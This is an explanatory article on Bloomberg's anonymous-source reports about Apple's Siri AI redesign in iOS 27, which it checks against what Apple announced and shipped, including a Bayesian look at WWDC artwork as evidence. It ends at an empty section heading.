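# Bloomberg's reports on the Siri redesign in iOS 27, and what Apple released

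## Siri from 2011 to the Google agreement of January 2026

In spring 2026, Bloomberg's Mark Gurman reported, citing anonymous sources, that Apple would redesign Siri, the iPhone's voice assistant, to hold a continuing conversation and take several requests at once. The new Siri would arrive in iOS 27, that year's version of the iPhone's operating system, and appear as a glow in the Dynamic Island, the pill-shaped area at the top of recent iPhone screens that shows alerts and ongoing activity. Apple announced it as Siri AI on June 8, 2026, and released it on September 14.

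*Apple tests Siri feature that handles multiple commands at once* (Reuters, 2026) relayed Bloomberg's report about the feature on March 31, the day it appeared. In April, *Apple has already teased Siri's new design coming in iOS 27* (9to5Mac, 2026) relayed Gurman's description of the new look. In its June announcement, Apple (2026) described "natural back-and-forth conversation", which an iPhone user could start by swiping down from the Dynamic Island. The September release was a beta in English. Apple (2026) promised French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish for October, and its newsroom page lists the arrival of more languages under October 26.

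Fortune (2026) pointed out that Siri AI delivered improvements Apple had first promised in 2024, so Gurman was writing about a product that Apple had already shown, scheduled and postponed.

### A voice assistant in the age of chatbots

A voice assistant is software that carries out spoken commands, traditionally one at a time from a fixed set. Apple introduced Siri with the iPhone 4S on October 4, 2011. In the launch announcement, Apple (2011) said Siri could place calls, send texts and email, schedule meetings and reminders, take notes, search the internet, find local businesses and get directions. A few of the examples already relied on context. If a user asked about needing an umbrella at the weekend, Siri would fetch the weather forecast, and if a user asked for a reminder to call Mom on getting home, Siri would look for "Mom" in the address book. This context was simple, such as a contact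 entry or the phone's location, and the old Siri (every version before Siri AI) still worked by matching a command to a task that engineers had set up in advance.

Siri went on sale with the phone on October 14, 2011, in English, French and German, and Apple labelled it a beta. Apple uses that word for the unfinished versions of iOS that it gives to testers every summer. It also uses it for single features that it ships to ordinary customers inside a finished product, as it did with Siri in 2011, its first AI features in 2024 and Siri AI in 2026. Someone who installed the finished iOS 27 in September 2026 therefore still got a beta version of Siri.

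In the early 2020s, chatbots changed what people expected from software like Siri. A chatbot answers free-form text or speech and keeps track of the conversation, so a user can ask "and the day after?" without repeating the question. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best known. It runs on a large language model, a neural network trained on text to predict what comes next. With enough training, such a model can answer questions, and when connected to other software, it can also choose actions, such as searching a mailbox.

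The large on-device model behind Siri AI has 20 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), up from 3 billion in its predecessor, according to TechRadar's *This is how Apple built 'a Siri that’s profoundly more capable'* (2026). The parameter count roughly indicates how much memory and computing a model needs. An on-device model runs on the phone itself, which keeps the user's messages and mail there but limits the model's size. For harder requests, the phone can send data to larger models on servers, but the user then has to trust the servers' operator. Apple has combined the two approaches since 2024.

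### What Apple demonstrated in June 2024

Apple presents its new software each June at WWDC, its Worldwide Developers Conference, and the timetable hardly varies. In 2026, for example, Apple (2026) gave developers a test version on the day of the opening presentation, offered a public beta the following month and scheduled the finished version, a free update, for the fall. Smaller updates with decimal numbers follow through the winter and spring.

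Apple's main version numbers jump from iOS 18, released in 2024, to iOS 26, released in 2025. iOS 26 was part of what iDrop News, in *Apple Software Chief Craig Federighi Explains Why Personalized Siri Still Hasn’t Launched* (2025), called Apple's new "26" lineup. iOS 27 followed in 2026. There was never an iOS 19, although people writing in early 2025 expected one.

At WWDC on June 10, 2024, Apple presented Apple Intelligence, its name for the AI features in its operating systems, and with it a more personal Siri. Apple (2024) said Siri would have personal context, meaning that it could search the user's own messages, mail and other data. A user could ask for the podcast that Jamie had recommended without remembering whether Jamie had sent a text or an email. Onscreen awareness would let Siri act on what was on the screen, for instance by adding an address in a text message to the sender's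 contact card. Siri would also carry out hundreds of new actions in and across apps, such as sending photos from Saturday's barbecue to a friend.

In the keynote example that people remembered, Kelsey Peterson, Apple's director of machine learning and AI, asked Siri when her mother's flight would land. Cult of Mac (2024) explained that Siri had to identify her mother and the flight she was on. Skift (2024) reported that Siri would take the flight details from an email or text and check them against live tracking for the current arrival time, and that it could also find the plans for a lunch reservation.

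John Gruber's *Apple Is Delaying the ‘More Personalized Siri’ Apple Intelligence Features* (2025), published on his Apple blog Daring Fireball, later explained why this is harder than it looks. Gruber noted that the old Siri could already work out who "Mom" was, but the user's mailbox may hold messages about several of her flights over the years, and Siri has to identify the current one. It then has to look up that flight's status and get it right every time, because a user who trusts a wrong answer may arrive at the airport three hours late.

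Apple planned to release the first Apple Intelligence features that fall, as a beta in U.S. English, and some others "over the course of the next year". In iOS 18, users could type to Siri, ask it how their Apple products worked and let it pass questions to ChatGPT. Siri also had its new look, with a band of coloured light around the edge of the screen when it was active, but iOS 18 did not include the part that Peterson had demonstrated.

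In 2024, Apple promised that Siri would keep context from one request to the next. Cult of Mac gave the example of asking for the time in San Francisco and then for the weather "there". The continuing conversation in Gurman's later reports was therefore partly an old aim, though a follow-up about the weather is much more limited than an open-ended exchange with a chatbot.

### The delay

On March 7, 2025, Apple spokeswoman Jacqueline Roy told Gruber in a statement that the more personal Siri would take "longer than we thought" and that Apple expected to roll it out "in the coming year". Gruber took this to mean Apple's product year, which runs from one WWDC to the next, and predicted that the features would come with the version after iOS 18. His reasoning was sound, because the features were missing from the test versions of iOS 18.4, and Apple would have had no delay to announce if it had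 still meant to deliver them in iOS 18.5 or 18.6.

Details of an internal Apple meeting leaked a week later. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Apple's Siri Chief Calls AI Delays Ugly and Embarrassing, Promises Fixes*, quoted Gurman's account, in which Walker, the executive in charge of Siri, blamed the delay on quality. According to that account, the technology worked properly only two-thirds to 80 percent of the time. That might be tolerable for a song request, but plainly not for the flight question. Although the figure is second-hand and failing to work "properly" could mean many things, the figure fits the reason Apple's executives later gave in public.

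Besides criticizing the delay, Gruber argued that Apple had "pitched a story that wasn't true", as Willison (2025) quoted in a second post that day. Gruber distinguished the Apple Intelligence features that Apple had demonstrated to journalists, all of which had shipped, from those it had shown only in concept videos, including the personal Siri, which it had now delayed indefinitely. Customers who had bought iPhones because of the promised features brought a class action.

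Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, answered the charge at WWDC in June 2025. He insisted in several interviews, which heise online summarised in *Apple software boss* (2025), that the Siri presented in 2024 had been real software. Apple had planned two versions of the underlying architecture. The first was running shortly before the 2024 conference, and Federighi recalled "high confidence" in delivering it, in an interview that Pixel Envy excerpted in *Apple Insists It Had a Working Version of Personalized Siri Features*. Apple aimed to release it in December 2024, or spring 2025 at the latest. Its engineers spent months connecting this version to more app functions and searches, then concluded that its design could not reach the quality customers needed, and moved to the second.

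Federighi and Gruber do not quite contradict each other, because software can run well enough for a company to film it and still fail on one request in four. Gruber objected that Apple advertised the features before anyone outside the company had seen them work. Federighi's assurance a year later that they had worked inside the company does not address that objection.

Apple said little about Siri at the conference itself. Dipanjan Chatterjee, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, called the silence "deafening" (Fortune, 2025). The executives did clarify that "in the coming year" meant 2026, as Tom's Guide reported in *Apple WWDC Interview* (2025).

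### Rockwell's explanation

The fullest account of the delay came a year later from Mike Rockwell, who had taken over Siri in 2025. Hours after the WWDC keynote of June 8, 2026, Rockwell told a group of journalists that Apple had built a first version the year before. That version was an incremental addition to the original Siri and used tool calling, in which a language model triggers functions in other programs. Rockwell said it worked but did not deliver the experience the team wanted. Apple chose a second design that required far more extensive changes. The team "tore it to the ground, rebuilt it from the ground up", as quoted in 9to5Mac's *Apple explains why Siri’s major iOS 27 overhaul took so long*.

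Rockwell and Federighi both said that Apple had a first version running, judged it not good enough, and switched to a deeper redesign, but they gave different dates. Federighi said the first version was running before June 2024, while Rockwell spoke of building one "last year" (2025). They may have meant the same software at different stages, since Federighi also described months of further work on it, but neither said so.

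Both men also had a reason to present the missed deadline as a result of high standards. TechRadar, in *‘We tore it to the ground’* (2026), found it debatable whether this explanation was satisfactory, because a company with Apple's talent and rival models to study might have known from the start what a real AI assistant would require. The core of the account is still believable, because Walker had described a quality problem behind closed doors in March 2025, before Apple had a finished product to promote.

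The team rebuilt Siri on new models that Apple had developed with Google. Rockwell left open whether Apple concluded that it needed outside help at the same time as it decided to start again, and TechRadar's reporter, who was in the room, could not tell.

### The agreement with Google

On January 12, 2026, Apple and Google announced a multi-year collaboration in a joint statement, which Google (2026) published on its blog. Apple would base the next generation of its Apple Foundation Models, the models behind Apple Intelligence, on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology. Gemini is Google's family of large language models and competes directly with the models behind ChatGPT. Apple had decided "after careful evaluation" that Google's technology offered "the most capable foundation". The new models would help power future Apple Intelligence features, including a more personal Siri "coming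 this year".

Under the agreement, Apple would use Gemini as the starting point for its own models rather than put Google's chatbot inside the iPhone. Those models would continue to run on Apple's devices and on Private Cloud Compute, a server system that Apple designed so that nobody, including Apple, can store or read users' requests. Asked in June how much of Google's assistant Siri AI contained, Federighi answered "none". In the statement, the companies did not disclose a price or how they would divide the work, and the only date they gave for Siri was the year.

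The wide date left Apple room for further delay. On February 11, 2026, Bloomberg reported in *Apple's Latest Attempt to Launch New Siri Runs Into Snags* (2026) that testing had run into trouble again. According to people familiar with the matter, Apple had planned to include the new abilities in iOS 26.4 in March, which would have confirmed Gruber's reading of the 2025 statement. Now it was working to spread them over later versions, and some might have to wait for iOS 26.5 in May or iOS 27 in September. Apple released the personal Siri to the public with iOS 27 in September, 27 months after Peterson had asked about the flight and about 15 months after the end of the year in which it had first promised to deliver it.

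## What Bloomberg reported from anonymous sources

Three weeks before he reported the February setback, Gurman described a second, larger Siri project that Apple planned for later in the year. Bloomberg covered it about a dozen more times before WWDC, in news articles and in Gurman's newsletter, Power On. The news articles used nearly the same words each time to describe their sources, as people with knowledge of the plans who asked for anonymity because Apple had not made them public. Apple usually declined to comment.

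### Campos

Gurman reported on January 21 in Bloomberg's *Apple to Revamp Siri as Built-In Chatbot to Fend Off OpenAI* (2026) that Apple would turn Siri into its first chatbot. The chatbot, code-named Campos, would replace the existing Siri interface on the iPhone, iPad and Mac. These details come from the reprint in the Malaysian newspaper The Star, *Apple to revamp Siri as a built-in iPhone, Mac chatbot* (2026).

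Gurman described two updates. The first, for iOS 26.4 in the coming months, would keep Siri's interface and add the abilities Apple had shown in 2024. Apple would unveil the second, Campos, at WWDC in June and release it in September. Users would still summon it by saying "Siri" or holding the side button, but they could then converse with it by voice or text.

Like ChatGPT, Campos would search the web, generate images, summarize information and analyze uploaded files. It would also read what was on the screen, change the device's settings and work inside Apple's own apps. A user could ask Siri to find a photo by describing it, and then to crop it or change its colours.

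Gurman reported that both updates would run on models from Google. The model for iOS 26.4 had 1.2 trillion parameters, 60 times as many as the on-device model that Apple later shipped, and would run on Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers. Campos would use a stronger model, comparable to Google's Gemini 3, and Apple and Google were discussing whether to run it on Google's servers. Apple was still discussing how much the chatbot should remember about its users, and was considering a strict limit to protect their privacy.

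The report contradicted what Apple had said in public. In June 2025 Federighi had told Tom's Guide that Apple did not want to send users "off into some chat experience in order to get things done". Gurman now reported that Apple had changed its mind because rivals had built conversational AI into their phones and ChatGPT had passed 800 million weekly users.

Gurman added that Apple was testing the chatbot internally as a standalone Siri app but did not plan to offer that app to customers. Two months later, he reported that Apple did plan to offer it.

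### Dates that did not hold

The June and September dates in the January report proved right, but the date for iOS 26.4 was one of several spring dates that proved wrong. Bloomberg had already reported on September 3, 2025, in *Apple Planning AI Web Search Tool for Siri to Rival OpenAI*, that Apple was building a web-answer system for Siri and aimed to release it in spring 2026. Apple called the system World Knowledge Answers internally, and some executives described it as an "answer engine". In January, Gurman still listed it among the features of the next Siri upgrade.

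Gurman had named the week of February 23 for the first test version of the new Siri, according to M.G. Siegler, who writes about technology on Spyglass. Siegler argued that Gurman's reporting had led "the entire market" to expect the new Siri in iOS 26.4. Apple itself had promised only the year, so when March passed without the new Siri, Apple missed an internal target that the public knew of through Bloomberg.

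iClarified's *Apple Delays Major Siri AI Upgrade as Testing Reveals Performance Snags* (2026) summarized the reasons Gurman gave for the delay in his February 11 report: the new Siri did not always process queries correctly, could take too long to respond, and had a bug that cut users off when they spoke quickly. Thurrott's *Apple’s Big Siri Update May Not Be Ready for iOS 26.4* quoted the report as saying that Apple had told its engineers to test the new features in iOS 26.5 instead. Gurman reported that the ability to search a user's personal data was especially likely to be delayed, and his example was close to the podcast request that Apple had presented in 2024.

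Apple also missed the fallback date. MacRumors' *iOS 27's Biggest New Feature Has 'Beta' Label* (2026) shows that by mid-May, Apple watchers expected the features only in iOS 27. On March 9, Bloomberg reported in *Apple Postpones Smart Home Display Launch as It Waits for New AI* (2026) that Apple was also holding back a smart home display because its interface depended on the new Siri. Apple had scheduled the display for spring 2025 and then March 2026 before moving it to later that year.

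Gurman's sources may have been right about all these targets, since Apple can set a date and miss it. But anyone can blame a failed report on a change of plan, and people outside Apple can rarely tell whether the plan changed or the tip was wrong. The February report is easier to believe than most because it described specific faults.

### What an insider can know

An employee with a test version of iOS can see that a feature exists, what it looks like and what Apple calls it. When several such people tell an experienced reporter about a feature, their accounts are fairly good evidence that Apple is building it. Bloomberg has also been right about Apple's plans before. It reported in 2025 that Apple would use a custom Gemini model, and the two companies confirmed this in a January statement, though they did not confirm Gurman's price of roughly $1 billion a year.

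The same employee cannot know whether Apple will release the feature, because Apple may not have decided yet or may change its decision. Apple builds some software only for testing. The January report described Veritas, an internal app that put the new Siri engine into a text chat, and said Apple did not plan to release it.

It is even harder to learn from a leak whether a feature works well. A tester may see it succeed a few times, but judging its reliability requires knowing how often it fails across thousands of different requests, and Gurman's reports on iOS 27 did not include failure rates. Apple's refusals to comment are not evidence either way, because the company declined to comment on both accurate and inaccurate reports.

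### A Siri app and rival chatbots

On March 24 Gurman reported that Apple was testing a standalone Siri app for the iPhone, iPad and Mac. MacRumors' *iOS 27 Siri Overhaul* (2026) noted that Gurman had earlier ruled out such an app, and concluded that Apple's plans had changed. That is plausible, because Gurman had correctly reported in January that the app existed inside Apple, though his forecast of what Apple would do with it was wrong.

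*Apple plans AI reboot with Siri app* (The Star, 2026), which carries the full text of Bloomberg's report, describes an app much like ChatGPT's. The app would show past conversations as a list or a grid, let users pin and search them, and accept documents and photos for analysis. Bloomberg had earlier spelled the code name "Campos" but now spelled it "Campo".

Apple was also testing a new look, in which Siri sat in the Dynamic Island and prompted the user to "Search or Ask". A "Searching" label would appear while Siri worked, and results would open in a translucent panel that the user could pull down to start a conversation. Gurman called this "one new design in testing" and warned that the final design could change, because Apple's designers usually try several. Other features in testing included a menu command in Apple's apps, "Ask Siri", which would send selected text or other content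 into a new conversation.

According to the March 24 report, employees already had versions of iOS 27 that could use personal data and read the screen. But many people involved in the work believed that most of the features Apple had announced in 2024 would not be ready until the fall.

Two days later, Bloomberg reported on Extensions, a system that would let chatbots from the App Store work inside Siri. ChatGPT was then the only outside chatbot that Siri could use. With Extensions, people who had installed Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude could send it questions through Siri and switch each service on or off in the settings. Extensions was separate from Apple's agreement with Google.

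For this report, Bloomberg had text from the test software as well as people's descriptions. The Star's *Apple plans to open up Siri to rival AI assistants* (2026) quotes a message in the software saying that Extensions "allow agents from installed apps to work with Siri". A quoted message is stronger evidence than a paraphrase because it is specific and anyone who later gets the software can look for it. But it shows only what Apple was testing in March. Bloomberg cautioned that the features could change or be delayed before June, and noted that Apple had said in 2024 it was working on a Gemini integration, which never appeared.

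On May 5, Bloomberg's *Apple to Let Users Choose Rival AI Models Across iOS 27 Features* (2026) reported that users would be able to choose among outside models for generating and editing text and images, as well as for Siri.

### Several requests in one prompt

Bloomberg's report on Siri handling several requests in one prompt appeared on March 31 (April 1 in Asia). Thurrott's *Apple Wants Siri to Act on Multiple Requests at Once* quotes Gurman's example of a user "asking Siri to check the weather, create a calendar appointment and send a message". The old Siri needed a separate request for each task.

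Gurman wrote that Apple was testing the feature and might release it with iOS 27. He also covered a "Preview" label that Apple was using internally for the new Siri, and World Knowledge Answers, the web-answer project that had missed its spring date. He wrote that Apple had not decided whether to include a keyboard that would suggest alternative words in iOS 27. Apple declined to comment.

The story changed a little as other sites retold it. MacRumors' *iOS 27 Siri Update Will Let Users Make Multiple Requests at Once* gives the example of getting directions to a place and then sending them to someone. That is harder than Gurman's example because the second step needs the result of the first, whereas Siri can check the weather and create an appointment independently of each other. MacRumors also wrote that the new abilities would "likely" carry a "Preview" label on release, which goes further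 than a report of an internal label.

Dozens of articles about the redesign appeared that spring, but they count as one source because they repeated Bloomberg's reporting. Reuters relayed the March 31 report. Five days earlier, Reuters' *Apple plans to open Siri to rival AI services, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) had relayed the Extensions report, adding only that Apple had not immediately responded. The Indian site ThePrint ran the whole March 24 article as ThePrint's *Apple plans AI reboot With Siri app* (2026), with a disclaimer that the text was "auto generated from the Bloomberg news service". Even the "people" Bloomberg cited may have worked on the same team and seen the same test version, which readers cannot check.

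### The April newsletter

In the April 19 edition of Power On, Gurman reported that the Dynamic Island would expand when the user called Siri, and added that the "Search or Ask" prompt would have a glowing cursor. MacRumors' *WWDC 2026 Graphic Teases Major iOS 27 Feature* (2026) also describes a "thin glow" around the edges of the Island and in the search bar of the Siri app. Gurman linked these effects to Apple's WWDC artwork.

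In the passage that 9to5Mac quoted, Gurman cited no sources and described the design only as "currently being tested within the company". 9to5Mac noted that the design could still change by June.

Only the details of the glow were new in April 2026, though later summaries often date the whole set of reports to that month. Gurman reported the back-and-forth conversation on January 21, the Dynamic Island design and the Siri app on March 24, and the handling of several requests on March 31. The confusion may have arisen because the March 31 report carried an April date in Asia, and because 9to5Mac's April article listed the older claims beside the new ones without saying when each first appeared.

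### The "always-on agent"

On May 12 Gurman reported that Apple was rebuilding Siri as an "always-on agent". An agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. Siri would draw on personal data and act across apps, according to 9to5Mac's *iOS 27’s ‘completely rebuilt’ Siri will include a new system-wide search gesture*.

Nothing in Gurman's description indicated that "always-on" meant acting without a request. The user would still have to say "Siri", press a button or use a new gesture, swiping down from the top centre of the screen. The swipe would open a search bar in the Dynamic Island, where the user could choose between Siri and outside services such as ChatGPT. Swiping down on a results card would open a conversation that looked like a thread of text messages. iClarified's *iOS 27 to Bring Massive Siri Redesign, Dynamic Island Integration* (2026)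 also mentions small cards in the conversation for the weather, appointments and notes.

Bloomberg's *Apple plans customisable camera for Pros, Siri design changes in iOS 27* (2026), a shorter version of the article, cited people with knowledge of the matter. Apple declined to comment.

### The illustrations of May 28

Eleven days before the conference, Bloomberg published its own drawings of the new Siri rather than screenshots. *Apple’s iOS 27 Siri overhaul and AI features previewed in new images* (2026) attributed the drawings to people with knowledge of the plans and to "information viewed by Bloomberg". The second phrase suggests that Bloomberg's journalists had seen some material themselves, but it could cover anything from a written description to a working phone.

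Bloomberg reported that a swipe from the top centre of the screen would open a menu with eight frequently used apps, and that the Notification Centre, the list of recent alerts, would open from the top left. A drop-down menu would offer outside AI services. The Camera app would get a Siri mode, which could send a photo to an outside AI service or to Google's image search.

Siri could find times when the user was free, spot overlapping appointments and write an email that included the user's availability. Bloomberg warned again that Apple often tests several designs and could show a different one in June. It also wrote that editing photos by typed or spoken instruction might not be in the first version of iOS 27.

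### A beta label and a possible waitlist

By then Gurman had also reported that Apple did not regard the new Siri as finished. In his newsletter from the weekend of May 16, he wrote that internal versions of iOS 27 labeled Siri a beta. He saw a "strong chance" that the label would remain in June's test version for developers, and said it might stay in the public release. According to iClarified's *Apple Could Launch Overhauled Siri With a 'Beta' Tag* (2026), the software also had a setting that let users opt out of the test.

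*What to Expect From Apple’s Big AI, Siri and Software Launch* (June 5, 2026), a long preview and Bloomberg's last report before the conference, said that Apple was now using both "beta" and "preview" internally. Gurman took this to mean that Apple would not market the new Siri as finished software. There was precedent, since the original Siri had kept its beta label for two years.

Gurman also raised "the possibility of a waitlist of some sort" (quoted in Chance Miller, *iOS 27*, 9to5Mac, 2026). Apple had used one in 2024, when iPhone owners had to request access to Apple Intelligence in the Settings app. Miller thought a slow rollout made sense for software with a new architecture, because Apple could collect feedback and fix faults along the way.

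In another new detail from the preview, conversations would sync between a user's devices through iCloud, Apple's online storage service, and users could have them deleted after 30 days, after a year or never, according to MacRumors' *iOS 27* (2026). MacRumors could not tell which features a waitlist would cover. Gurman's sources could see the beta label on their own phones, but a waitlist depended on a decision about September that Apple may not yet have made.

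## The WWDC artwork and the glowing interface

Gurman also pointed to evidence that Apple itself had published. On March 23, Apple (2026) announced the dates of WWDC in a press release with a graphic showing the "26" of the conference's logo glowing on a black background. The news site AppleInsider called the effect a "light bloom", meaning that the brightness spills over the shape's edges. 9to5Mac noted that Greg Joswiak, Apple's head of marketing, posted a video with the same glow.

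Apple did not explain the artwork. Its press release promised "AI advancements" but did not mention Siri, and the caption said only that the artwork represented the conference.

### What Gurman saw in it

On April 19, Gurman wrote that the graphic offered "a glimpse of the revamped Siri interface", according to MacRumors. He thought the highlighted "26" looked like the glowing cursor beside the "Search or Ask" prompt that the Dynamic Island would show when a user called Siri. The thin glow around the Island and the Siri app's search bar would have the colours of Siri's animation. He attributed the graphic's black background to the effect being most striking in dark mode.

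In May Apple put a new graphic on its websites showing the logo of Swift, its programming language, as a white bird on black with faint coloured highlights. Gurman linked this graphic to the new Siri too. 9to5Mac's *iOS 27’s new Siri design will look like this, per report* quoted him as writing that the logo had "the same colors" as Siri's animation and text fields in iOS 27. He added that Apple was keeping to a dark theme because the new Siri had no light version, at least for now. MacRumors' *iOS 27 Siri Redesign Will Use Dark Color Scheme* (2026) listed the colours as pink, dark blue, purple and orange, while 9to5Mac's writer saw gold and blue.

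A week before the conference, Apple replaced its first tagline, "Coming bright up", with "All systems glow". MacRumors' *Apple Teases Next Week's WWDC 2026 Event* (2026) said the new tagline probably hinted at the Siri design that "leaked images" had shown the week before. Those images were the drawings in Bloomberg's *Apple’s iOS 27 Siri Overhaul and AI Features Previewed in Images* (2026). iDrop News' *‘All Systems Glow’* acknowledged that Joswiak's six-second clip for the tagline showed only a glowing Apple logo, then cited Gurman to explain its meaning.

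### How much the glow adds

Gurman already knew roughly what the interface looked like when he interpreted the graphic. He had reported the Dynamic Island design and the "Search or Ask" prompt on March 24, a day after Apple published the artwork and almost four weeks before he linked the two. Without that report, a glowing number could stand for almost anything, and even people who knew about the leaks interpreted it differently. *Apple's WWDC 26 invites give us cheeky clues*, from the gadget magazine T3, speculated that glowing circles might appear on the left of the Island, opposite the camera lens, but allowed that "coming bright up" might just mean a brighter future for Siri.

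Some sites then used the artwork to support the leak. Gurman had warned that the design could change before June. AppleInsider doubted that it would, because Apple was already marketing it, and the phone site PhoneArena argued that Apple would not work design cues into its publicity unless it planned to ship them. Both sites counted the leak twice, because they assumed that the artwork showed Siri, and the main reason to think so was Gurman's report. Later that week, MacRumors reran its April 19 article nearly word for word as *Apple Teases Major iOS 27 Feature*. It had changed the headline so that Apple, rather than a graphic, teased the feature, although Apple had not commented in between.

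Some illustrative numbers show roughly how much the glowing artwork supported the reports of a redesign. Suppose a reader who trusts Gurman's sources is 80% sure, before seeing the artwork, that Apple is building a glowing Siri. Suppose also that Apple would choose a glowing graphic 60% of the time if it were building one and 30% of the time if it were not. In 100 such situations, the redesign is real in 80, and Apple uses a glowing graphic in 48 of those. It also uses one in 6 of the other 20. The redesign is therefore real in 48 of the 54 situations with a glow, so seeing the artwork would raise the reader's confidence from 80% to about 89%.

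This is Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability on new evidence. It multiplies the odds before the evidence (4 to 1) by how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false (here 2) to get 8 to 1.

Nine percentage points is a modest gain, and it shrinks if Apple often uses glows in its artwork anyway. If Apple would use one half the time without any redesign, the reader's confidence rises only from 80% to about 83%. If it would use one 60% of the time whatever it was building, the confidence stays at 80%. The artwork alone could not have revealed the design. With the original numbers, someone who had never heard of the leaks and gave such a redesign a 5% chance would end up at about 10%.

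Even these figures probably overstate the artwork's value as evidence, because Gurman chose the glow as the meaningful feature after he had seen the picture. If Apple had drawn a pill shape or a speech bubble, someone could have matched that to Siri as well.

### Earlier WWDC artwork

Apple does like glows. It had used one in the publicity for at least two of the five previous conferences, in 2021 and 2024.

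The 2024 invitation showed a glowing circle in blue, pink, purple and a yellowish orange. TechRadar's *Apple's WWDC 2024 invite reveals when to tune in* suggested that the circle might stand for the ring-shaped main building at Apple's headquarters or hint at AI features. iMore's *Apple just dropped another hint at iOS 18's massive Siri upgrade* noted Siri's colours in the conference branding and predicted an overhaul. Apple did announce one, but little more than the coloured light arrived with iOS 18, so even a correct reading of the artwork did not show whether the software worked.

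The 2024 graphic also had a black background. BGR's *Is Apple's WWDC 2024 Invite Hiding Any Easter Eggs?* joked that this might mean a night mode for the iPhone, and warned that people who look for hints long enough can see ones that aren't there. The black background in 2026 was therefore weak evidence that Siri would have a dark design.

The 2025 artwork is the best match. Apple first used a glass-like rainbow and then, a week before the conference, a glass-like Apple logo with the words "Sleek peek". At the conference it announced Liquid Glass, a new look for all its software, which Fortune described as the emphasis of a low-key event. But MacRumors' *Apple Shares New 'Sleek Peek' Teaser Ahead of WWDC 2025 Next Week* (2025) connected the logo with a glass-like redesign because one was already rumoured. In 2026, too, the artwork seemed to fit an earlier leak.

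In 2021, Apple's WWDC artwork also seemed to match a leak, but the prediction based on them was wrong. The tagline was "Glow and Behold", and the artwork showed Memoji, Apple's cartoon faces, looking into the light of a laptop. They all wore glasses with app icons visible in the lenses. TechRadar's *iOS 15 could get upstaged by Apple Glass at WWDC 2021* described this as a possible hint that Apple would introduce augmented-reality glasses, which lay digital images over the wearer's view. It also cited a new Bloomberg report that Apple might reveal a headset within months.

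Others were more careful. Tom's Guide's *Apple WWDC 2021* said the icons were much more likely a reflection of the MacBook's screen. The Loop's *Gruber, WWDC, and Apple Glass* (2021) quoted Gruber, who recognized a joke about a much-shared clip of Federighi opening a MacBook. He wrote that an announcement of glasses was possible but that he "wouldn't read too much into it". Apple announced no glasses that June, and Forrester's *WWDC 2022 Keynote* noted a year later that Apple still had not mentioned glasses or a headset.

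Earlier guesses based on WWDC artwork have also been wrong. Fortune (2015) interpreted a black square with rounded corners on that year's invitation as a new Apple TV, the company's television box, but Apple did not introduce one until September.

Readers rarely hear about such cases because people who collect Apple's hints mostly choose the ones that came true. PhoneArena supported its reading of the 2026 graphic with "Hi, Speed", the slogan for an event where Apple announced 5G iPhones, and "Far Out", which preceded satellite messaging. AppleTrack's *A brief history of Apple event invites & Easter eggs* says it omits any event without a known hint. To find out how often the artwork predicts anything, someone would have to count every invitation, including dull ones like those in T3's *WWDC 2019 invites stay tight-lipped about all the features*. The guessing seems to be roughly what Philip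 Elmer-DeWitt (2013) called it in *Via The Verge*, a "parlor game" among journalists.

### The interface that Apple shipped

Siri AI appears in the Dynamic Island. Apple's June 8 announcement did not mention a glow, but people who tried the first test version saw coloured light there. MacRumors' *Hands-On With iOS 27's Siri AI* (2026) describes a glassy bubble with bright colours that pops up when Siri starts. The technology site All Things How describes a swirling orb that expands in the Island and replaces the light around the edge of the screen. In JC Mobile App Studio's *One week with the new Siri, and the honest verdict* (2026), a developer who ran the same test version captioned a screenshot "a glowing orb in the Dynamic Island". Gurman was right about the place and the light, but he had reported a thin glow around the edge of the pill, whereas these testers describe a bubble or an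 orb.

The "Search or Ask" prompt kept its name. It opens when the user swipes down from the top centre of the screen, and it replaces Spotlight, the iPhone's search function. Anshuman Jain's *iOS 27 Added One Gesture to the Dynamic Island* explained that users could previously reach Spotlight only from the Home Screen, whereas the new panel opens on top of any app. *Siri AI and Apple’s Trickle-Up Strategy*, a July MacStories review based on a month with the test versions, found that the search box could tell whether a user wanted to open an app or ask Siri something longer. That ability matters more in daily use than the glow does. In the April description, the prompt appeared whenever the user triggered Siri, but Jain treats the swipe and the side button as separate ways to reach Siri, with the swipe opening the "Search or Ask" panel.

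Siri's answers also appear much as Gurman had reported in March. MacRumors' *Siri AI in iOS 27*, a guide written during the summer's testing, describes an animation that plays while Siri processes a request, and then the bubble expands into a short response. Swiping down on the response opens a text bar for follow-up questions, with a button for adding pictures or documents. The guide does not mention the "Searching" label that Gurman reported.

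The new gesture uses a swipe down from the top centre of the screen, which had opened the Notification Center since 2011. PhoneArena found that the swipe changed function only after the user switched on Siri AI. Engadget's *iOS 27 preview* described the arrangement as tidy but a bit cramped, since a swipe from the top right already opened the Control Center, the panel of quick settings. The gesture also depends on the phone. In the first test version, Jain could not get it to work on the iPhone 16e and 17e, which can run Apple Intelligence but have the older notch instead of the Dynamic Island. Apple's *iPhone User Guide* for the finished iOS 27 still lists the swipe as a way to use the Dynamic Island.

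The dark colours remained at least in the Dynamic Island, where iGeeksBlog's *Here are all the new Apple Intelligence features in iOS 27* describes a change from the colourful edge light to a darker interface.

The glowing cursor, which Gurman had originally compared with the "26", is harder to confirm. MacRumors' summer guide covers the "Search or Ask" panel in some detail but does not mention a glowing cursor. It describes the Siri app as a set of cards with a search button, and does not mention a glow around a search bar. A reviewer could leave out details this small, so Apple may have kept, changed or dropped them before September.

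## What Apple announced and released, compared with the reports

Apple published two press releases about Siri AI on June 8, one on the assistant alone and one on all of that year's software. In the first, Apple said that Siri AI could, for example, find a restaurant that a friend had recommended in a message, or get a hotel confirmation number from an old email. A user who got a text about a potluck dinner could brainstorm with Siri about what to bring and then add a recipe to the Notes app. Siri AI could also search the web for when and where to see the next solar eclipse, and users could ask follow-up questions about almost any answer.

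Apple had already promised in 2024 that Siri would search personal data, be aware of what was on the screen and take actions in apps. The web answers, open-ended conversation and Siri app went beyond those promises. The app was a chat window of the kind that Federighi had argued against a year earlier. Apple syncs its history through iCloud, so a user could start a conversation on a Mac and continue it on an iPhone.

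The rest of the release described ways to use Siri AI without opening the app. On the Mac, users could control-click text, an image or a file and ask about it. The iPhone's Camera app got a Siri mode, which could split a restaurant bill or estimate the nutritional content of a plate of food. When drafting an email, Siri could copy the user's usual style with the recipient, such as short bullet points for a manager.

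### From the developer test to the October languages

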